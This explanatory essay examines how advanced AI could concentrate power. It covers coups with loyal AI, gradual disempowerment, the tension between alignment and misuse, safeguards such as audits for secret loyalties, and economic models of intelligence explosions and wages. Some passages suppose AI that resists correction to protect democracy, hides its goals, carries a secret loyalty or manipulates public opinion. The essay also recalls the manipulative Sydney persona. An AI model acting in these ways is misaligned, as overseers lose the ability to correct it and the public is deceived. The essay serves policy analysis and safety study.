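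Neither condition is likely to hold without effort. The best models need supercomputers, each generation costs more than the last, and developers have strong incentives to keep control of them. Spreading powerful AI widely also increases the risks of misuse and misalignment, and the essay concludes that the benefit probably isn't worth those risks. Nobody knows how fast progress will be, and leading companies openly plan to have AI improve itself, which could make the jumps between generations much larger.

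Democracy might also survive if the ASI protected it by refusing any order that would violate people's civil liberties. Power would then rest with the system, so people would need good reason to trust its values. A small group would still decide how to train it. If that group were not yet powerful enough to escape oversight, legislators could make it open the training process to inspection and train the system to value liberal democracy. It is far from clear how to write, pass or enforce such a law, and legislators would need to act before the technology arrived.

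Such a system would also have to resist correction. AI researchers call a system "corrigible" if people can change its goals or switch it off. Corrigibility is usually a safety feature, but here it would let the controller retrain the system to stop protecting anyone's rights. An incorrigible system would prevent that, but nobody could fix a mistake in its idea of democracy. Even a system without mistakes might prevent people from ever adopting a better form of government.

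*All Watched Over* (2026) argues that no single party should be in charge, including the AI. It holds that developers should train in guardrails, but that a model's good character can't replace the democratic process. A reader's comment on *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* raises the practical concern that an ASI could manipulate public opinion to get any political outcome it wanted without breaking a law, in which case elections would continue but would not determine the outcome.

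### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that ordinary commercial and political decisions could permanently end human influence, even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system plots against anyone.

The argument starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well. One reason is that people steer them deliberately, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Another is that all three depend on human work and thought, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative, even when those in charge do not care about people's welfare. This dependence is easy to overlook because no society has ever existed without it.

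Wages make up about 60 per cent of US GDP and consumer spending about 70 per cent. People mostly earn money by working, and their spending shapes what the economy produces. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, companies that insist on human staff or close human oversight will lose to those that don't. Workers then lose their income and, with it, much of their influence over production. This process can speed itself up, since people have little reason to train for jobs they expect AI to take.

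Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI that writes, recommends and converses could keep such an ideology going. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from early 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material became part of the training data for later models. People then found they could easily get similar behaviour from other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, but it persisted partly because AI models readily reproduced it.

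A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and relies on machines for policing and defence has less need to keep its citizens content. It can also spot unrest earlier and suppress it more easily. If AI drafts and interprets the laws, they may become so complicated that people need AI to find out what their rights are.

Rising wealth could hide much of this loss of power. In the milder version, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people become richer than ever but control a shrinking share of the economy and understand less of how their government works. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to afford food and housing even though the economy is booming.

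Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, tell a similar story but focus on the incentives of the powerful. In their account, large companies first hire fewer junior staff because AI can do entry-level work, then lay off the junior staff who remain, and then begin laying off managers. Eventually only the top executives are left, and some boards may replace them with AI too. Drago and Laine admit that this last step is speculative, and that regulation, unions or sceptical managers could slow the earlier ones.

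Automation also makes wealth more useful. At present, rich people and companies often struggle to turn money into results because talented people are rare, hard to recognise and sometimes unwilling to do the work. A brilliant mathematician may not want to work on advertising, for example. With automation, anyone who can pay for the hardware can run another copy of a capable AI worker, and people who have only their labour to offer lose their main source of power. Drago and Laine fear that the families that owned capital when AI replaced labour would stay on top permanently, and that nobody else could rise by talent.

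Drago and Laine argue that powerful institutions look after ordinary people because those people provide taxes or profits and could threaten the institutions' hold on power through votes or unrest. Once most revenue comes from AI, they argue, the state would no longer earn back what it spends on schools and roads. They compare this to states that live on oil and neglect their citizens, though Norway and a few other oil states have shared the wealth widely. They add that even if parents still wanted human teachers for their children, the state would have no incentive to fund the schools.

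They suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. If the share from taxes on AI companies and the businesses around them rose towards the share that oil supplies in those two countries, that would be a sign that the curse was taking effect.

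Drago and Laine expect people to remain in charge of powerful institutions, at least for a while, so in their scenario power becomes concentrated among owners and officials. Kulveit and colleagues think much of that power could instead pass to AI systems, which would work too fast and on too large a scale for their owners to supervise.

Both arguments depend on the claim that institutions will stop serving people once they no longer need them. This is open to doubt, because voters already support pensions and care for people who will never repay the cost. Citizens will also still be able to vote when automation begins, and could use their votes to secure an income or a share in AI companies before their influence declines.

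Kulveit and colleagues answer that a remedy in one area can make people more vulnerable in another. If the state pays everyone an income from taxes on AI, people escape poverty but come to depend on a state that no longer needs them. If the state regulates AI-generated media to protect people from manipulation, it gains control over what they see and hear. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help with both problems, but it would also make the state more sensitive to public opinion just as AI was gaining influence over that opinion.

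Losses in one area also lead to losses in the others. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of those profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did for decades, and the friendlier laws and attitudes that result make it richer. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this process. Their examples show that remedies can backfire, but not how often or how badly. A country that introduced a generous public income while its courts, press and elections were still strong might do much better than one that waited.

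A gradual concentration of power could also make a sudden seizure more likely. Forethought lists governments no longer depending on taxpayers as one condition that would make coups more likely, because citizens would be less able to resist.

### The tradeoff between misalignment and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that many alignment techniques plausibly lower the risk of an AI takeover but raise the risk of catastrophic misuse by people, because aligned AI would also be a reliable tool for doing harm. Training that makes a system predictable and helpful also lets people use it to carry out a long plan.

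One widely used method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. Another, constitutional AI, uses feedback from an AI model instead. Companies use both to make models refuse harmful requests, but either would also work for a developer with worse intentions. The researchers who introduced constitutional AI acknowledged that it would make harmful systems easier to train. A small amount of further training can undo a model's refusals, so whoever has the model can change what it will do.

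Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think that alignment logically has to increase misuse. Much depends on whose goals the system shares. If it served everyone whose interests matter morally, there would be nobody left out to use it against. But it would be hard to keep it that way, because somebody who controls the system could retrain it to serve a smaller group.

It also matters whether the system's goals change when its controller's do. A system that matches its controller's current wishes but does not adjust when they change is poorly suited to a long and complicated plot. It may also gradually stop matching anyone's wishes and become a takeover risk itself. A system that adjusts to every change avoids that problem but is much more useful to a controller who wants to seize power.

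A partially aligned system might be safe enough not to seize power itself, but not controllable enough for people to seize power with it. Or people might be able to control it well enough to carry out one disastrous act, even if it is unsafe in the long run.

The size of the tradeoff also matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that alignment research cuts the chance of an AI takeover from 20 to 5 per cent but raises the chance of a human takeover from 5 to 10 per cent. If at most one of these can happen, the total chance of a takeover falls from 25 to 15 per cent, and the research is well worth doing. If the chance of a human takeover rose to 25 per cent instead, the total would be 30 per cent, and the research would have made things worse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call their conclusion necessarily speculative. They examine only a few techniques and argue more about the direction of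 the effect than its size.

Some measures could reduce both risks. Research on robustness, which aims to keep a system's behaviour stable when somebody tries to trick it, may make misuse harder without making the system more obedient. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more hopeful about social measures, such as slowing the race between developers, requiring independent risk assessments and making companies liable for harm. They expect these to affect misuse more than a sudden AI takeover, because misuse depends on people's motives, their access and who is watching them. Society can do little about a sufficiently powerful system with hostile goals once it is at large.

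### Objections

80,000 Hours observes that fear of misaligned AI might deter plotters, and Forethought accepts that people are less likely to attempt a coup with AI that is obviously misaligned. But a system that hides its real goals would not cause that fear, and a coup might succeed for a time before the AI turned on the coup's leaders. The deterrent also weakens as alignment improves, so it would offer the least protection when AI was most useful to a plotter. It could still delay a coup in the early years, when nobody is sure how far to trust these systems.

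Another objection is that powerful people will defend their own positions. A coup by a technology executive would threaten legislators, generals, judges and every rival company, who between them have money, lawyers and soldiers. Forethought also relies on this self-interest to some degree. Few leaders can be sure of gaining the decisive advantage themselves, so most have reason to support rules that stop anyone from using it.

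Incumbents can defend themselves only while they have comparable strength and can see what is happening, and secret loyalties and hidden capabilities would deprive them of warning. Some incumbents are also the people most likely to attempt a takeover. A president with loyal AI systems would already be in office, and many of the people whose job is to restrain him may owe him their careers. Self-interest does not protect against gradual disempowerment either, because a minister who automates an office or a chief executive who replaces staff with AI gains from the decision and hardly notices the collective loss.

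Forethought argues that many people who would never set out to overthrow a government might seize power if they happened to get the chance. If so, modest barriers that keep such chances from arising could prevent most attempts, even though a determined plotter could get around them.

AI may also stop improving before any of this becomes possible. Forethought acknowledges that its risk factors require much more advanced AI, and that experts disagree about whether and when such AI will arrive. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

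How much a plateau would help depends on the level at which AI stopped improving. If that was below the ability of a competent soldier or official, rulers would still need people and the arguments would mostly fail. If it was roughly human ability, nobody would have an ASI that could defeat all opposition, and rivals would have time to catch up with the leader. But human-level AI workers would still be enough for a loyal workforce and for most of the gradual route, if they were cheap enough and had capable robots. A plateau is therefore a good answer to the claim that democracy ends by strong default, but a much weaker answer to the intelligence curse.

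### Safeguards and the premises they would break

The most direct safeguard is AI that follows the law. It would refuse illegal orders, as a human soldier might, so the people in control could not assume that an AI workforce would carry out any order. Forethought recommends writing this rule into contracts between AI companies and governments, and into model specifications, the documents that describe how a developer wants its systems to behave.

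Requiring AI systems to obey the law would not be enough to prevent a coup. Some steps towards one may be legal, such as giving a system a secret loyalty, so developers would have to prohibit them separately. A leader who controls the legislature can also change the law. Forethought tentatively suggests a firm rule that autonomous weapons never fire on a country's own citizens, which would leave the human army to deal with any domestic uprising. This rule would be easier to apply than a general duty to obey the law, but it could also go wrong in unusual cases.

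Audits could expose an AI's secret loyalty by looking for hidden objectives in the model, its training data and the code that produced it. Auditors would need deep access and AI tools nearly as good as the developer's. This is one reason Forethought opposes merging all advanced AI development into a single project unless other dangers require it. If there were only one project, nobody outside it would be competent to inspect its systems, and any AI the project used to inspect itself might share the secret loyalty. Strong internal security would complement the audits if it also restrained the most senior executives.

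The argument assumes that one person can give the decisive order, which would be false if several parties had to approve it. An army could divide its autonomous weapons among many officers, so that a general who wanted to use a large force would need their cooperation. Alternatively, a state could require several officials to agree before large forces acted together, and perhaps allow a court to block unlawful orders. Buying systems from several independent suppliers would similarly limit what any one company could do. Under these arrangements a ruler would again need help, but from dozens of people instead of hundreds of thousands. A small group is easier to bribe, threaten or replace, so it would matter a great deal who appointed its members.

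The argument assumes that a small group has much better AI than everyone else, which shared access is meant to prevent. Forethought would generally make planning and strategy tools widely available, but would give hacking tools first to the people who protect critical systems. It would never distribute military capabilities widely, and would have several government bodies oversee them. Wide distribution is also dangerous. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* warns that it is difficult to find AI that is strong enough to counterbalance the leaders but too weak for its owners to take over with it, and that policing this AI might require surveillance that concentrated power again. Forethought's proposal to share the more sensitive capabilities with auditors, legislators and opposition parties avoids some of that danger.

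An already powerful leader could try to dismantle any of these protections. Forethought replies that some are hard for a leader to remove alone. For instance, a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service by itself, and people who would lose access or a veto have reason to resist. Protections that reduce productivity only slightly would also give a leader fewer excuses to abolish them. These are reasons to put the protections in place early, before anyone has AI that could help with a coup.

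Most of these safeguards would do little about gradual disempowerment, because they don't keep institutions dependent on people. Drago and Laine want to preserve that dependence by building AI that makes human workers more productive instead of replacing them, and later by giving everyone control of AI that serves them personally. They also want to strengthen democratic institutions before the incentives change. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring people's loss of influence as it happens, for example by tracking AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, and recording how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. But companies would still have an incentive to replace workers whenever AI was cheaper, so keeping people economically necessary might mean giving up some of the wealth that makes AI attractive.

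## Economic models of leads, growth and wages

The arguments about coups depend on one developer being able to pull far ahead of the rest, and the intelligence curse depends on workers losing most of their current income to AI. Economists have models of both processes that are simple enough to work through by hand, but the results are very sensitive to one or two numbers that nobody has measured well.

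### Research that speeds itself up

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object that an explosion doesn't necessarily follow, because the remaining discoveries may be harder to make even if each machine is a better researcher than the last.

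A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets these two effects against each other. A fixed stock of computers runs one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so the same computers can then run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (6, then 18), the doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many (3, then 4.5), they last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress in the model becomes infinite after eight months. The number of researchers doubles each time, so progress accelerates whenever the number of papers required grows by less than a factor of two.

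Forethought sums this up in one number, r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers:

length of the next doubling = length of the last doubling × 2^(1/r − 1)

The formula follows from the definition. If total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for each doubling of efficiency, then each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. Twice as many AI researchers do that work, so the time it takes is multiplied by half that factor, or 2^(1/r)/2.

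Suppose the first doubling of software efficiency takes four months. If r = 2, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before, so the next four take about 2.8, 2, 1.4 and 1 months, and software is 32 times as efficient within a year. If r = 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, so the first five take 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 months, and the same gain takes more than ten years. If r = 1, every doubling takes four months.

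Progress can be very fast for a while even if r is below 1. Forethought imagines that the first doubling after full automation takes a month. At r = 0.7 each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last, but software still improves about thirtyfold in the first year. That could matter a great deal for power, because a rival or a legislature would have to respond within that year.

Forethought takes its estimates of r from the research group Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. The last column below shows the formula's result for each estimate.

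| Field | Central estimate of r | Length of each doubling relative to the last |
|---|---|---|
| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning, use of data | 1.6 | 0.77 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 | 0.94 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | 1.19 |

Forethought considers computer vision the most relevant of these to frontier AI. The 5th to 95th percentile range for r in vision is 0.8 to 2.4, which includes both fading and explosive progress. Early work at Epoch suggested that r for large language models was at least as high. But counting researchers measures research only roughly, since average researcher quality may have changed. The vision figure also concerns the compute needed to train a system, whereas the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run each one.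 Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, find the evidence for increasing returns suggestive but highly uncertain, because the data are weak and the models misspecified. They call for targeted experiments.

Describing software progress with a single number also implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and separates progress into efficiency, which is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing on tasks it can already perform, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can perform. If only efficiency improves, companies can run more AI researchers, but the tasks that still require humans limit overall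 progress. If only capability improves, the AI workforce doesn't grow, and the same computers have to cover more tasks. An intelligence explosion requires a return above 1 on both efficiency and capability.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both 95 per cent intervals extend well below 1. When he simulated the uncertainty in the inputs, an explosion occurred in 49 per cent of runs. It occurred in none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. An explosion could also build slowly. By the formula above, with a return of 1.07, each doubling would be only about 4 per cent shorter than the last, so the doubling time would halve only after 15 doublings.

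### The compute bottleneck

Sceptics doubt that software can improve so quickly on a fixed stock of computers, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. According to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and the rest for final training runs. A million AI researchers sharing the same machines might spend most of their time waiting. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate how far extra researchers could make up for a shortage of experiments, but their results were inconclusive.

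Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically also reduced the computation needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of computers could run more of them each year. This is plausible for small experiments. The argument is weaker if the benefits of the most valuable discoveries appear only at large scale, and there is some evidence that they do. Hans Gundlach and others found that recent algorithms improve large training runs much more than small ones.

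Cunningham and colleagues illustrate an extreme version, in which capability equals training compute multiplied by the smaller of algorithm quality and compute. With 10 units of compute, raising algorithm quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing unless compute also increases. They also suggest a more hopeful reading of Gundlach's finding, which is that researchers may have looked for algorithms that suit large computers only because they kept getting larger computers.

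AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the work. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI cuts the compute needed for one of them by a factor of 100. The total falls from 1 to 0.505, so efficiency slightly less than doubles, and further work on the improved process would barely reduce the total. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt.

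Tadepalli's 49 per cent is an estimate of how often AI could replace human thinking fast enough for an explosion, assuming that shortages of compute for training or experiments never become decisive. If such shortages could become decisive, the estimate should be lower.

Time is a separate constraint, because each new generation of AI takes a while to design and train. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), calls this the generation time. He proves that capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit in before then. If every generation takes at least a month, there can be at most twelve a year, and progress stays finite however much each one adds. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time arbitrarily close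 to zero. When improvements help produce further improvements, he still regards the default outcome as growth that is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

### What a four-month lead is worth

If two developers follow the same path four months apart, and software efficiency doubles every six months, as Forethought estimated for 2025, the leader's software is 2^(4/6), or about 1.6, times as efficient as its rival's. If AI then makes research ten times faster, the leader makes 40 months of ordinary progress in the four months before its rival reaches the same point and starts to speed up. By then, the leader's software is 2^(40/6), or about 100, times as efficient as its rival's.

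The rival is still only four months behind and would catch up in that time if the leader stopped, but the gap in their capabilities has grown from modest to enormous. In the earlier example, a developer with 10 per cent of the world's compute needed AI more than nine times as good as everyone else's to overpower them. A 1.6-fold advantage falls far short of that, while a hundredfold advantage easily exceeds it. This is the basic economic case that a short lead could become a decisive strategic advantage. Ord likewise expects self-improving AI to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

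If returns diminish strongly, leads shrink instead. At r = 0.5, once a doubling takes 64 months, a four-month lead puts the leader only about 4 per cent ahead. The result also assumes that the leader keeps its best systems to itself. If it sells them, its rival's research speeds up too, and if somebody steals them, the lead disappears immediately.

Software efficiency does not translate directly into military strength, either. A hundred times as many AI researchers might design a remarkable drone in a week, but producing it would still require building a factory. They might do more damage through hacking and persuasion, which need no factory. Cunningham and colleagues think AI progress is more likely to accelerate first on tasks with easily checked answers, such as programming and mathematics, than across all economically useful work. The resulting lead would be uneven. Hacking might improve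 early because its results are easily checked, but the ability to run an occupied country probably would not.

The speed would also reduce the time people had to respond. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI will probably drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, because the total cognitive labour of AI systems is growing more than 500 times faster than that of people. It illustrates this by speeding up the twentieth century tenfold, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Courts and legislatures would not speed up to match, so they could adapt in time only if progress were slower or they prepared in advance.

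### Outgrowing the rest of the world

A country with a lead in AI might dominate other countries without attacking anyone, by growing faster for long enough. Whether a lead in time turns into dominance depends on the shape of the growth curve.

Under exponential growth, output increases by the same percentage every year. If two countries both double their output each year and one is a year ahead, the one ahead always has twice the output of the other. A leader that keeps a higher growth rate can still widen its lead. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 30 per cent a year while the rest grew by 3 per cent, it would have nine tenths of the total after about 14 years. An early start alone would not produce this. The leader would have to keep others from adopting whatever made it grow so fast.

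When growth is faster than exponential, the growth rate itself rises, and an early start is enough. A simple version is:

output = 1 / (years left before the model's limit)

Here the growth rate is proportional to output, so an economy that is twice as large grows twice as fast in percentage terms. As a distant precedent, the economist Michael Kremer found that the population's growth rate over the past million years was roughly proportional to its size. If the leader has ten years left before its modelled output becomes infinite and the follower has eleven, their outputs are 1/10 and 1/11. The leader then has 1.1 times as much output as the follower, or 52 per cent of the total. When the leader has a tenth of a year left, the follower has 1.1 years left, and their outputs are 10 and 0.91. The leader now has 11 times as much, or 92 per cent of the total.

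Meanwhile, the follower's output has grown tenfold. Nobody has taken anything from it, and its citizens may be delighted with their new wealth, but it has lost nearly all its influence in the world. A government that foresaw this would have strong reasons to sabotage or even attack the leader early, while the two countries were still almost equal.

The lead can widen without output becoming infinite. Under one of Ord's rules, each round of improvement adds the square of current capability, so capability that starts at 1 grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. A leader one round ahead is at first twice as capable as its rival, then 3, 7 and 43 times as capable. The lead would widen in this way even if every round took a full year.

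Growth of this kind does not require AI to improve itself quickly, because better AI also raises output, and the extra income pays for more computers and data, which make AI better still. Tom Davidson, Anton Korinek and others worked out when such loops together produce acceleration, and Cunningham and colleagues apply the result to AI. Roughly, growth accelerates if the strengths of the software loop and the spending loops add up to more than 1. For example, hypothetical strengths of 0.6 for software, 0.3 for spending on training and 0.2 for spending on research add up to 1.1, although none of the loops would be strong enough alone.

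This also applies to a single company, with revenue in place of national output. A company with the best model earns more and can buy more chips, so its commercial lead may grow. But outside investment has so far covered much of what AI companies spend, and investors can also fund a company that is behind. That keeps rivals competing for as long as investors think they can catch up.

Growth would eventually reach limits. Sites, energy and raw materials run short, machines take time to build, and physics limits how good a chip can be. Ord notes that exponential growth eventually runs into a limit and turns out to be the start of an S-curve, which flattens at a finite level. He thinks the same could easily be true of an intelligence explosion. Opposition can slow growth long before it reaches a physical limit. In the United States, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre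 projects in the first three months of 2026.

Suppose instead that output in the example above can't rise above 10. The leader has 11 times the follower's output when it reaches that ceiling, but the follower reaches it a year later and the two are equal again. Whether the lead lasts depends on what the leader does in that year. The holder of a temporary advantage may not use it to stop others from catching up, as the early American nuclear monopoly shows. A leader that did, by seizing its rivals' chip factories for example, could make the advantage permanent.

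Growth also tends to spread. Copying a discovery is usually cheaper than making it, so followers can grow quickly without doing all the research themselves. A country at the frontier buys chips, minerals and machinery from other countries, so they share in its income, and it usually wants to sell them its products. Its own investors may prefer to build abroad, where land and power are cheap. This makes outgrowing the world harder than the equation implies, unless the leader chooses to keep its AI at home and can make nearly everything it needs. No present economy is close to that self-sufficient, though an AI-run economy might eventually be.

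### How much income goes to workers

A country's dominance over others is separate from how income is distributed within it. Workers receive 60 per cent of US output, and the owners of capital, which includes buildings, machines and software, receive the other 40 per cent. How this split changes as AI adds to the stock of capital depends mainly on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily machines can replace people. If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the cost of capital, and firms respond by using 1.5 per cent more capital per worker, the elasticity is 1.5.

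In the standard model, where the elasticity is constant and both workers and capital earn what they add to output:

capital income / labour income = starting ratio × (growth in capital per worker)^(1 − 1/elasticity)

The ratio of capital's share of income to labour's starts at 40/60, or 0.67. Suppose capital per worker rises a hundredfold. At an elasticity of 1.5, the exponent is 1/3, and 100^(1/3) is about 4.6. The ratio rises to 3.1, which leaves labour with 1/4.1, or about 24 per cent of income. At an elasticity of 0.8, the exponent is −0.25 and the ratio falls to 0.21, so labour's share rises to about 83 per cent. Workers gain in this case because machines are plentiful but of little use without workers, who are scarce.

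| Elasticity | Labour's share | Output per worker | Average wage | Income from capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 24% | 14.8 times | 6.0 times | 28 times |
| 1 | 60% | 6.3 times | 6.3 times | 6.3 times |
| 0.8 | 83% | 3.6 times | 4.9 times | 1.6 times |

Wages rise about fivefold or sixfold in every row, so the labour share can fall without workers becoming poor. Workers earn more at an elasticity of 1.5 than at 0.8. But the owners of capital gain far more, which matters if wealth brings influence. Kulveit and colleagues would call this relative disempowerment.

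In the table, the number of machines grows but people and machines keep their present roles. AI could also take over tasks that only people can do now, which can reverse the reassuring result for low elasticities. Tadepalli models AI research as a set of complementary tasks with an elasticity of 0.61. As a rough illustration, the results below come from applying his formula to a whole economy in which AI supplies 100 times as much labour as people do.

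| Share of tasks AI can do | Labour's share of income | Average wage relative to no AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 5 times |
| 90% | 34% | 23 times |
| 99% | 1% | About the same |

Wages rise very high while some essential tasks still need human workers, because those tasks limit total output. Once AI can do nearly all of them, a worker earns only as much as the AI that could replace them would cost, and wages fall back to their starting level. The calculation leaves out land and energy, and people might then have to compete with machines for both.

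On this account, rising wages early in automation would be poor evidence that workers will be safe later. Those years would also be citizens' best chance to secure a share in AI companies. Capital income could be spread widely through pension funds or a public dividend, and the model does not specify who would own the machines.

These models usually assume that AI improves at everything together. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the recent review of growth under transformative AI by Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek, like one by Charles Jones, largely sets aside the possibility that AI will improve much faster at some work than at the rest. If it does, programmers could lose their bargaining power years before nurses or electricians, and labour's overall share of income might change slowly even as some occupations collapse.

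So far the effects on the whole economy are small. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years, which implies slightly less work for people. The survey is weak evidence about superintelligence, because the tables above describe economies with far more capable AI than any of these firms had used.

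### How much AI speeds up AI research now

There is more evidence about AI research, mostly from the companies that do it. Cunningham and colleagues collect several of these companies' reports. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared its models' decisions about research with those of its staff, Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

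Results from companies' tests of their own models are more mixed. The models generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but they solve few complex debugging problems. Lines of code are also a poor measure of discovery, since an AI system can write many without finding anything new.

Cunningham and colleagues use reports like these to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration, with no growth in staff or computers. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, for example. Their condition multiplies three quantities together, and progress accelerates if the product is above 1:

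- the growth of algorithmic efficiency relative to the growth of research effort, which they put at 1 because both have roughly tripled each year
- the proportional increase in research effort that one extra point on the index brings
- the number of points gained for each proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency, which is about 6.5

One extra point therefore has to increase research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. To estimate the actual increase, they start in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out and studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Engineers surveyed by Anthropic reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points, that is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, which is a gain of 9 per cent per point. By this estimate the feedback exists but is too weak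 to sustain acceleration. Reaching the threshold would have taken a more than ninefold gain in productivity over those 16 points.

The fourfold figure is very probably too high. In a survey of technical workers, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found self-reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. A twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4 per cent per point. Engineering is also only part of research, so making engineers faster speeds up research by less.

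But the threshold is uncertain. In one of the estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the first quantity would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to roughly 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent that Anthropic's survey suggests. OpenAI's hundredfold increase would raise the threshold, because if research effort is growing faster than assumed, each unit of it is achieving less. It is reasonable to conclude that AI progress is not yet self-sustaining, but the data cannot rule out the opposite.

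Cunningham and colleagues expect the feedback to strengthen, since each recent generation of models has helped researchers more than earlier ones did. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says the evidence for bottlenecks is not strong enough to exclude a long and rapid acceleration. Tadepalli's near-even odds, reached by a different method, suggest similar uncertainty. The two results are compatible because Tadepalli asks whether recent trends could eventually support an explosion, whereas Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the conditions for one already hold.

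The pace of AI progress may be a poor indicator of whether it has become self-amplifying. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adapts the reproduction number that epidemiologists use for infections. Progress is self-amplifying if each improvement leads to more than one further improvement of the same size, just as an epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person. An epidemic can be growing while the number of patients is still small, and AI progress could similarly become self-amplifying before anyone noticed an acceleration. Progress could also be very fast for other reasons, such as heavy spending on chips, without being self-amplifying.

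Outsiders mostly lack the data needed to detect the change. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures for the share of research budgets that AI companies spend on running AI systems as researchers, and few for how much computing the companies have used to train models since 2024. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) makes visibility into the automation of AI research its first priority. Until companies publish such figures, people at the leading company will be best placed to see that its lead is about to widen.

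## Historical evidence from coups, weapons monopolies and oil states

Economic models describe how a lead might grow, but the best available evidence on what people do once they have one is historical. It bears on whether anyone can seize a state without many people's help, whether a large technological lead lets its holder dominate everyone else, and whether rulers neglect citizens they do not need. Coups provide by far the most evidence, with hundreds of cases to compare, whereas there has been only one nuclear monopoly.

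### What makes a coup succeed

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) checked the events in 14 earlier datasets against news reports and other records. They counted illegal, overt attempts by soldiers or other members of the state to unseat the chief executive, and called an attempt successful if the plotters held power for at least seven days. They found 457 attempts in 94 countries, and 227 of them (49.7 per cent) succeeded. Attempts became less common after the mid-1960s, but 12 of the 18 from 2003 onwards succeeded. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, which covers 1945 to early 2026, lists 472 successful coups and 408 failed attempts (a success rate of 54 per cent).

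Because plotters choose when to act, these figures do not mean that anyone who tries to overthrow a government has an even chance. *When Coups Win* (Capozza, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which plotters act as soon as their prospects justify the risk of execution, so the success rate reflects how much risk they will accept and not how strong the government is. If that is right, AI that made coups easier might hardly change the success rate. Suppose plotters act only when they have at least an even chance, and AI raises their chance of success from 10 to 60 per cent in many countries. There would be far more attempts, but about the same share would succeed as now.

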